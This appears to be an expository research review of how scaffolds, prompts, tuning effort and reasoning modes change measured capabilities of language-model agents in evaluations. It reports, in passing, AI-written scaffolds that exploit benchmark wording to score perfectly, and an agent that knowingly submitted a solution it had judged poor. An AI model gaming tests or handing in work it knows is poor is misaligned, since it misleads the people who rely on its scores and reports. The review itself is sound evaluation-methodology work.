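In the survey, most techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and some gave more than 20. The evidence for scaffolding is thin, because the only estimate comes from one agent on one coding benchmark. There is no estimate for Tree of Thoughts or Parsel. METR couldn't use LATS in its own experiments because the method assumes that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each.

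The measure also omits the compute used to run the model. LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem as the few-shot prompting it was compared with, so part of its gain may come from making more attempts. Davidson and colleagues list this compute separately but don't compare methods using equal amounts of it. They warn that most techniques help only in particular domains, whereas extra training tends to improve a model more generally. They also don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

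UK AISI compares the benefits of elicitation to those of increasing training compute between five and twenty times. Based on the numbers, this figure appears to come from Davidson and colleagues' survey. If so, it presents the survey's minimum estimates as a range. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its results come from models of 2023 and earlier. Reasoning models now write a chain of thought unprompted, so the old gain from asking for one should not be added to their scores.

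### METR's experiment with GPT-4 agents

In a 2024 experiment, METR measured the effect of a developer's training separately from the effect of an evaluator's scaffold. OpenAI's post-training (the training that follows the initial training run) raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30% with METR's basic agent. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent produced a gain of similar size.

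METR's own changes to the agent then brought the score to 38%. These changes included tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The scores of 30% and 38% each have a 95% interval of about six points on either side. The difference is 8 points, give or take 8.5 if the errors are independent, so the data fit anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the small improvement, because the agents could use 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need, and their scores had levelled off by that point.

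The choice of scaffold could also lower measured performance. An implementation of ReAct and a version of AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. An evaluator who had used either one would have underestimated GPT-4.

METR may have overestimated the gain from post-training, 26 points before rounding, because it spent only a day or two prompting the raw model. It also chose some tasks partly because its agents could sometimes solve them, which may have inflated the differences between agents. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and left out several obvious techniques, so a better-equipped team might have gained more than METR's 8 points. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get from a model already trained to act as an agent, but it still expected substantial room for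 improvement.

METR's result is less favorable to scaffolds than Davidson and colleagues' survey, but the two don't directly conflict. METR measured changes in percentage points on a mixed set of agent tasks, while Davidson and colleagues collected published successes, often on the benchmarks where a technique worked best. In addition, METR's baseline already included OpenAI's post-training.

More recent work doesn't simply replace either estimate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives models larger token budgets, compresses their context when it grows too long and lets them resubmit answers, all within one ReAct-style scaffold. The paper describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what extra compute can achieve, since it didn't test branching or search guided by a scorer. Extra compute helped little on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but the results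 don't show whether the models lacked the knowledge, the grader could no longer distinguish good answers, or the scaffold didn't suit the task.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge an evaluator's effort only if the report describes it, and most academic papers don't. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They could obtain the full text of 4,766 and used a language model to extract the settings from each. The table gives the share of papers that reported a setting, among those to which it applied:

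| Setting | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting for the model | 1.18% |

The last figure rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. None of the 705 education papers in that comparison reported every setting. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

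Missing details don't prove that a test was poor, and the audit covers academic studies in applied fields rather than safety tests by developers. It also can't show how many results would change with better elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the possible effect with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They lower a score of 80.8% to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also switches to a different model. The example shows how losses can multiply, since nine steps that each kept 90% of a score would leave only 39% of it, but it doesn't measure the effect of a scaffold.

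The proposed VERSIO-AI checklist has 13 items, including the exact model version, evaluation date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding, prompts and sampling settings. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how they combined repeated attempts. In its protocol, UK AISI asks evaluators to use an appropriate baseline and to report negative results as well as positive ones.

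For a scaffolded test, the essential information might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | one planner and four workers with Python; the model picks the best of three attempts; code and prompts attached |
| Budget | at most 2 million tokens per task, 600,000 used on average |
| Tuning effort | two people for three weeks; 31 versions tried on 300 development tasks |
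| Result | 46% on 400 held-out tasks |
| Baselines on the same tasks | 39% for one simple agent; 44% for the best of several simple agents at the same token cost |

The planner and workers scored seven points higher than the simple agent, but the entry for equal token use shows that extra attempts alone could gain five of those points. Without the baselines, a reader might credit the planner and workers with the whole lead. Another team can also use the record of tuning to see what it would have to improve on.

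Publishing everything about an evaluation of dangerous capabilities can create a risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends giving independent reviewers a report on the elicitation process and transcripts of individual runs. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a detailed account of their evaluations on request, but can remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish.

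## How far does the choice of scaffold move the scores of current agents?

The same scaffold can help one model a lot and another very little. When an evaluator changes both the model and the scaffold, the rise in score therefore has no unique division between the two. Take these invented scores:

| | Bare | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 74 |

Going from bare A to scaffolded B raises the score by 34 points. If the evaluator adds the scaffold first and then changes the model, the scaffold gets 20 of those points and the model 14. If the evaluator changes the model first, the model gets 30 and the scaffold only 4. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the scaffold does less for B than for A, which statisticians call an interaction:

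(74 − 70) − (60 − 40) = −16

If the interaction were zero, the order would not matter. Averaging the two orders attributes 12 points to the scaffold, but neither model gains 12 points from it.

An evaluator who tested only model A without a scaffold and model B with one would know the total difference in score, but not how much came from the model and how much from the scaffold. A third score would let the evaluator divide the difference by counting either the model change first or the scaffold change first, but not both ways. Measuring the interaction between model and scaffold requires all four scores, and a general claim about scaffolds requires several models, each run in several scaffolds.

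### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace collected such a grid of results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants, which call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the study, which means publishing the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting data. Five models attempted 139 questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, three times in each of three scaffolds:

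- **ReAct:** one loop of thoughts and actions.
- **Planner-actor-rater:** one call plans, another acts with tools, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back.
- **Planner-then-executor:** one call writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh call carries it out.

The table shows accuracy on Level 2 and the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out attempts interrupted by a software fault that affected only the Claude models.

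| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 25.0 |

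Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Within the Claude family, the Level 1 results fit that prediction, with gaps that shrink from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, but on Level 2 Opus has the largest gap of any model. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, but not in the predicted direction, so Starace rejected the prediction. GPT-5.5, which did best with ReAct, does have the smallest gap on Level 2, but a model that starts high has less room to gain, so its small gap is weak evidence of low sensitivity.

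The gains from planning don't come from more tool calls or longer outputs. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor, and it produced the most output tokens. Gemini with planner-then-executor was both the most accurate combination on Level 2 and the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer.

### How much of the 28 points is structure?

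The ReAct scaffold kept a web browser that the model had to operate step by step, whereas the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28-point gap therefore can't be attributed to structure alone. Between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, Opus's scores differed by only 1.3 points.

The study's best evidence that structure matters comes from two other models, which did show clear differences when the scaffolds had the same tools. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor, so the better scaffold depended on the model.

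The software fault adds more uncertainty. Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that the client software did not recognise, which ended 314 attempts early, all by Claude models in planning scaffolds. Counting these attempts as failures gives Opus a Level 2 gap of 14.0 points, half the headline figure. Leaving them out may overstate the gap, because the fault tended to hit runs long enough for the software to have trimmed their history, and those runs may have been on harder questions. If the 43 attempts that Opus lost to the fault with planner-actor-rater had succeeded as often as its ReAct attempts did, the gap would be about 23 points.

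Starace had also planned to run the models with reasoning on, but turned it off for all of them because the cost was unpredictable. A separate planning call may help a model more when it cannot think at length before acting, so the gaps may not carry over to ordinary use.

Chance also inflates the gap, just as it inflates the best score among many scaffolds. Because the gap can never be negative, its confidence interval can exclude zero even when the choice of scaffold has no effect. For GPT-5.5 on Level 2, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.9 to 13.2 points, but the interval for the direct difference between its best and worst scaffolds runs from −1.6 to 13.2. GPT-5.5's gaps of about 4 to 6 points are therefore compatible with no effect.

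### Claude Code and Codex against simpler loops

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have developed for their own models. If models perform much better with these specialised scaffolds than with general ones, evaluators who use general scaffolds will underestimate them. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing the models' time horizons with each kind of scaffold. Time horizon is METR's measure of ability, based on how long tasks take people.

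METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several calls propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR then resampled the results many times (the bootstrap) and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe did better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

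METR looked for technical causes before accepting this result. It read transcripts of tasks where the products had done much worse, and rescored correct answers that the grading code had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised the token limit for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

Some failures came from behavior suited to interactive use. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway. METR's tasks run without human input, so the products might compare better in everyday use.

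METR describes its adaptations of the two products as rough, and it didn't test GPT-5-Codex, the model variant that might use Codex better. The bootstrap percentages show that the direction of any difference is uncertain, but they don't show that the difference is small.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, reached a similar conclusion about vendors' scaffolds with newer models. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but scored 7.9 points higher in the open-source scaffold OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra never had its best score in Codex.

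### Why one gap is large and the other small

The GAIA and METR results can both be right, because Starace measured the distance from the best scaffold to the worst, while METR asked whether a specialised scaffold beats a competent general one. A bad scaffold can lower a score by many points even if no scaffold improves much on a decent one. METR had already seen scaffolds lower scores in its 2024 experiment, when two ready-made agents did worse than its basic one.

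METR compared each product with the general scaffold that suited its model better. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Claude Code and Codex would probably have looked better if METR had swapped the two general scaffolds.

Competent coding scaffolds can differ little in accuracy but greatly in token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with nearly identical instructions. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of these differences could be due to chance. But Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the Goose scaffold and 1.15 million in OpenCode. The scaffolds count tokens differently, which may explain part of that 40-fold difference.

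Scaffold size is a poor guide to scores too. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, but its reported scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times larger. The scores come from the agents' developers and involve different models and dates, so they show only that a simple loop can score well.

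In Li and colleagues' experiments, large score gaps between scaffolds often came from ordinary settings, such as time limits on commands. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 in OpenHands, but only 19 in a minimal scaffold called PI. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs, across two benchmarks and various models, ended stuck in a command that never returned.

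One pair of runs shows the effect on a single task. While editing an image, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, left out the instruction that closes the image program. In the PI scaffold, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline and the model never received another message. When Kimi made the same mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, the command timed out after 300 seconds. Kimi then worked out what was missing, found that the program had already saved the image, and passed the task.

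OpenHands had a different problem with Kimi. It stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and this ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. Kimi had its best score in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. METR looked for faults of this kind and tried to repair them before comparing scaffolds, which could by itself make the differences it found between them smaller.

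The evidence is mixed on whether the gaps between scaffolds shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists SWE-bench Verified scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Opus range covers fewer scaffolds and combines two models. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores in four scaffolds were within 0.9 points of each other.

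### What a share of variance means

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, compared how much of the variation in scores models and scaffolds each account for, and report a very small share for scaffolds. They used a test framework called Corral to run GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on tasks from eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation and identifying ions in a solution. Each model ran both in ReAct and in a loop with structured tool calls. The study included over 25,000 runs.

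The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict success. The language model's reasoning ability, which they had estimated from separate diagnostic questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

Each factor's share of the variance depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. In the invented table at the start, the model accounts for 70% of the variance, the scaffold for 21% and their interaction for 9%. Suppose instead that B scores 44 without the scaffold and 64 with it. The scaffold still adds 20 points to A, but its share rises from 21% to 96% because the two models now score nearly the same.

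Corral used models of very different strength but only two scaffolds, both simple loops with the same tools, which tends to make the scaffold's share small. The 1.5% shows that these two loops were almost interchangeable, but it is little evidence about scaffolds that decompose a task, check answers or manage a long history.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, tested more varied scaffolds and found that the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for a much larger share of the variance, about a quarter. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks with three runs each. On tasks that involved finding facts in long patient histories, Gemma4-26B scored 49% in the ZeroClaw scaffold and 77% in Codex. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in accuracy on the questions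 they all answered, which is consistent with the hung commands and broken edits in Li and colleagues' runs.

A second experiment in Corral is better evidence of a limit on scaffolding. Ríos-García and colleagues copied steps from earlier successful runs into the agent's history before it started. In routine work such as building a machine-learning model, one or two copied steps raised the score above its usual level. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, only a nearly complete solution helped, so a good start did not make up for these models' weak reasoning later on.

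### A small model ahead of a larger one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a builder model writes the scaffold for a target model. A small model with a scaffold beat a larger model without one on questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each builder could refine its scaffold on 195 questions with known answers, and the researchers then scored the scaffold on a set of 3,900.

Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, and the larger GPT-5.4 answered 61.9%. Across 57 scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3%, and the best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 91.2%. On these questions, the average scaffold improved GPT-5.4-mini's score more than switching to the larger model did. The researchers didn't report a score for GPT-5.4 with a scaffold, so we can't tell whether scaffolds help the larger model as much.

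Much of the improvement also came from code that answered questions without the target model. In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In another run, by Claude Opus 4.7, they answered practically all of them, so the score of 87.9% almost entirely measures the program Opus wrote rather than the target model. Across the runs where this was recorded, the share of questions answered by code had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy.

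Some of these programs exploited regularities in the benchmark. On BigToM, the wording of a question often reveals whether a character saw an event, and scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 raised accuracy from 50.3% to 100%. Such scaffolds would probably fail on questions worded differently.

With scaffolds it wrote for itself, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1%, still above GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. No stronger model supplied the method, but while building the scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini had the labelled examples and several rounds of testing, which a model without a scaffold doesn't get.

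A second target, Gemini-3.5-flash, makes it possible to fill in a complete table. These are averages over scaffolds from the same five builders:

| Target model | Bare | With scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 75.0% | 26.2 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 76.1% | 87.1% | 11.0 |

The score rises 38.3 points from bare GPT-5.4-mini to scaffolded Gemini. Scaffolding accounts for 26.2 or 11.0 of those points, depending on whether the scaffold or the model is changed first. Even this table isn't a clean test, because the builders wrote a different program for each target.

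Scaffolds could also hurt the stronger model. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, Gemini scored lower with the scaffold than without it, mostly where its score without the scaffold was already high. GPT-5.4-mini never scored lower with the scaffold.

The researchers describe a "headroom law", in which gains are larger where the bare score leaves more room for improvement, with a correlation of 0.75. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a low bare score raises both the gain (the scaffolded score minus the bare score) and the headroom (100% minus the bare score).

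### Whether model rankings survive a change of scaffold

On GAIA's Level 2, each scaffold put a different model first, so evaluators can't compare models with just any scaffold, even if they need only the order and not accurate scores. GPT-5.5 came first with ReAct, Claude Opus 4.7 with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini with planner-then-executor. The planner-actor-rater result depends on how the analyst handles the attempts interrupted by the software fault. If they count as failures, GPT-5.5 comes first with that scaffold too.

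Li and colleagues found larger reversals on Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 of 63 | 31 of 63 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 of 63 | 34 of 63 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 of 63 | 33 of 63 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 of 63 | 38 of 63 | −30.2 |

Each task ran only once, so Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could easily be chance. If the results are independent, the 38-point swing between OpenHands and PI is about three standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it, even though it is the largest of several contrasts. PolyWorkBench shows a similar reversal, with Claude Opus 4.8 leading GLM-5.1 by 13.8 points in Claude Code and trailing it by 8.3 in Codex.

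Smaller reversals are less convincing. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed conduct rules for banks. One Qwen model ranked first, with 93.6%, when a reviewer checked its work, and last, with 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's policy. With 156 cases per combination of model and scaffold, the uncertainty intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, and the test for an interaction between model and scaffold fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

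Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well model rankings on whole leaderboards carry over from one scaffold to another. They analysed nearly 30,000 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. They measured agreement as the share of the variation between models under one scaffold that would carry over to another, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect agreement). It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. The estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds; the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

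*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to conflict with this. It found that rankings stayed stable when the scaffold changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 for the best methods. But Ndzomga ranked complete agents, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, and tested whether a subset of tasks would put them in the same order as the full benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also found that benchmarks rank fixed pairings reliably, with values from 0.94 to 0.99. A leaderboard can therefore be a reliable guide to the best agent but a much less reliable one to the best model.

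Adding tasks doesn't solve this. If V is the variance between models' average abilities across scaffolds, W is the variance due to the interaction between model and scaffold, and k is the number of scaffolds, then the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

V / (V + W/k)

however many tasks the benchmark contains. When V and W are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

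## Do models trained to reason still gain from these scaffolds?

Starace measured the wide gaps between scaffolds on GAIA with the models' reasoning turned off. A model trained to reason can do much of a scaffold's work itself, splitting a problem, checking a step and trying again within one long output. Prompts that only ask for this now add little, and some multi-agent workflows that used to help no longer do. The remaining gains come mostly from what a single output can't supply, such as a fresh context, independent samples or a check against something outside the model.

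### From the scaffold into the weights

Developers can use a scaffold's sampling and selection to produce training data. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, a filter removes those that end in a wrong answer, and further training on the rest makes similar chains more likely. Reinforcement learning also makes rewarded outputs more likely, so if splitting a problem or catching a mistake tends to lead to right answers, the model does it more often.

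*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts how often reasoning models backtrack on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 backtracked an average of 156 times per answer. It averaged 237 backtracks in wrong answers and 122 in right ones, probably in part because the questions it got wrong were harder.

When a model retries inside one output instead of through a scaffold, the original question stays in the context, so the model avoids the losses that Bu and colleagues measured between pipeline steps. But the abandoned attempts also stay in the context and can influence the next one, and the model, rather than the scaffold, controls when to stop.

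More internal reasoning helps only up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced models to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop early. A 32-billion-parameter version of R1 at first gained about 3.2% per 500 tokens, but beyond 12,000 tokens extra reasoning lowered accuracy. Accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens on easy problems, while hard ones benefited from up to about 8,000.

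Raising the reasoning-token limit may also change nothing. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of search accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used only 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether the limit was 1,000 or 20,000. Reasoning greatly improved results with weak prompts, but strong prompts already scored near the maximum without it.

### What prompts added before and after

Even before reasoning models became common, chain-of-thought prompts helped mainly on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found 110 papers from three 2024 conferences that compared these prompts with direct prompting, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

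They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and got the same pattern. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. In knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, only 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant gain. MuSiQue showed no overall gain, although its questions take several steps to answer.

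A further experiment separated planning from calculation. The model first wrote a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a word problem. It then either gave the answer at once, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to software to run. On many datasets, the plan alone explained little of the improvement. Working through it helped more, and running it in software usually worked best. For these models, a chain of thought mainly helped by carrying out calculations.

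Sprague and colleagues note that a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, so even the small gains outside mathematics might disappear if both methods used the same amount. All the models they tested are now old, and the study is best read as a record of what prompting alone could do.

Two months later, Nori and colleagues compared a more elaborate scaffold with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. The scaffold, Microsoft's Medprompt, finds solved examples similar to the question and includes chains of thought that GPT-4 wrote for them. It then runs the question several times, shuffling the answer options, and takes a majority vote. These are scores on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions:

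| Model and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, five solved examples | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 84.4% |
| o1-preview, no examples | 96.0% |

Without a scaffold, o1-preview beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt and cost less to run, though it scored lower on the clinical-knowledge part of MMLU (93.6% against 95.8%). The models differ in other ways besides their training to reason, so the comparison can't show how much of o1-preview's lead came from that training.

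The more useful test applied each part of Medprompt to o1-preview separately. Five solved examples significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples had neutral or negative effects on most other benchmarks. A prompt written for the task helped slightly, and voting across independent attempts improved results on every benchmark. Training had therefore replaced the part of Medprompt that elicits reasoning, but not the voting.

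Voting was expensive, though. On MedQA, GPT-4o with a few examples scored 88% at a cost of about $5, GPT-4o with Medprompt scored 92% for $50, and a five-way vote of o1-preview scored 96% for $500. Some MedQA questions are faulty, so 96% may be close to the highest possible score.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School began a series of reports on prompting in 2025. The first, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found that small changes to the prompt or the scoring method could produce very different results from the same model. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence that a prompt works. The fourth report tested expert personas, which are prompts that tell the model to act as, for example, a maths teacher. According to Penn Today, Meincke said that people had assumed personas would really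 help, "but it matters less today". A persona adds no model calls and gives the model no method for the task, so its declining value is only indirect evidence about scaffolds that split a task or vote among answers.

### A reasoning prompt that helps one model and hurts another

The effect of a reasoning prompt still varies widely between models. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household scenes, using both a direct prompt and one that asked for reasoning. On questions that required imagining the scene from another viewpoint, the reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 14.8.

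Some of the correct answers Qwen lost may have been lucky guesses. With the direct prompt, it passed 90% of the yes-or-no consistency checks in English but almost none in most other languages, which suggests that it had not worked out the viewpoint.

On the hardest level, models had to describe the scene as a graph in JSON, a strict data format. With the reasoning prompt, the share of valid JSON fell for 11 of the 13 models, and for Mistral-7B it fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. An evaluator who graded only the final graph would record these formatting failures as poor spatial reasoning. Pan and colleagues think the written reasoning used up tokens the models needed for the graph. They left models with native long reasoning to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether training to reason removes the problem.

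### The same model with thinking on and off

A cleaner test of absorption keeps the model fixed and turns its thinking on or off. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with openPangu-Embedded-7B, an open-weight model that can answer directly or reason first, at a length it sets itself. Thinking alone raised its score on every benchmark, by 1.0 point on GSM8K and 26.7 points on AIME 2024, though AIME has only 30 problems.

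They also ran the model in four multi-agent workflows. In Plan-and-Execute, one call writes a plan and another follows it. In Reflection, the model answers, then criticises and revises its answer. In Interactive Debate, several copies exchange answers before a final call picks the most common one. In Adversarial Debate, two copies must defend opposing answers in front of a judge.

| Benchmark | Single call, thinking off | Best workflow, thinking off | Single call, thinking on | Workflow tested with thinking on |
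|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 61.7% | 67.8% (Reflection) | 65.9% | 64.5% (Plan-and-Execute) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86.9% | 91.8% (Reflection) | 90.0% | 91.6% (Interactive Debate) |
| HumanEval | 84.1% | 92.7% (Plan-and-Execute) | 95.7% | 91.5% (Reflection) |

Reflection with thinking off scored higher on the first two benchmarks than a single call with thinking on. So an outer loop could help this model about as much as its training to reason. But another loop, Adversarial Debate, lowered the GSM-Hard score by 13.3 points.

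Combining workflows with thinking brought little benefit. For each workflow tested with and without thinking on the same benchmark, the gain shrank or became a loss when thinking was on. The effect went from +1.7 to −1.4 points for Plan-and-Execute on GSM-Hard, from +3.4 to +1.5 for Interactive Debate on ARC-Challenge, and from +4.9 to −4.3 for Reflection on HumanEval. This fits the uncertain evidence from Kim and colleagues that extra agents help less when a single agent is already strong.

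However, the differences with thinking on are small. The HumanEval loss is seven problems out of 164, or about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, and the other two differences are smaller relative to their standard errors. Li and colleagues report only one workflow per benchmark with thinking on, never the one that did best without thinking. They tested one small model and did not compare the workflows with a vote that used the same amount of compute.

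One example suggests that part of the problem lay in the scaffold. In a debate with thinking enabled, most copies of the model favoured one answer, but the final call returned another, although it was prompted to choose the most frequent one. Counting the votes with a few lines of code would have prevented this error.

On ARC-Challenge with thinking off, Reflection had the highest accuracy and used few tokens on average, while Interactive Debate came close in accuracy but used many more. Most questions used either 2,000 to 4,000 tokens or 6,000 to 10,000, and the failures were concentrated in the higher range. Some debates used about 70,000 tokens. With thinking on, failed attempts again used substantially more tokens than successful ones. High token use was mostly a sign that a question was difficult for the model.

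### Inputs longer than a model can use well

Scaffolds have a clearer role when the input is too long for one context. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep the input outside the model's context, as a variable in a Python session. The main model initially sees only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the text, splits it and sends pieces to further model calls. The code saves the results in other variables, one of which becomes the answer.

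Suppose a model is given a list of 1,000 questions and must find every pair whose types meet some condition. There are 499,500 pairs. A program can have the model label each question's type once and then compare the labels in code, so the model never has to consider the pairs.

The table gives results for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with sub-calls to the cheaper GPT-5-mini. OOLONG tasks require totals over a long list of questions, and OOLONG-Pairs tasks concern pairs of those questions. The last column is F1, and the others are benchmark scores out of 100.

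| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5, single call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
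| Recursive scaffold, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

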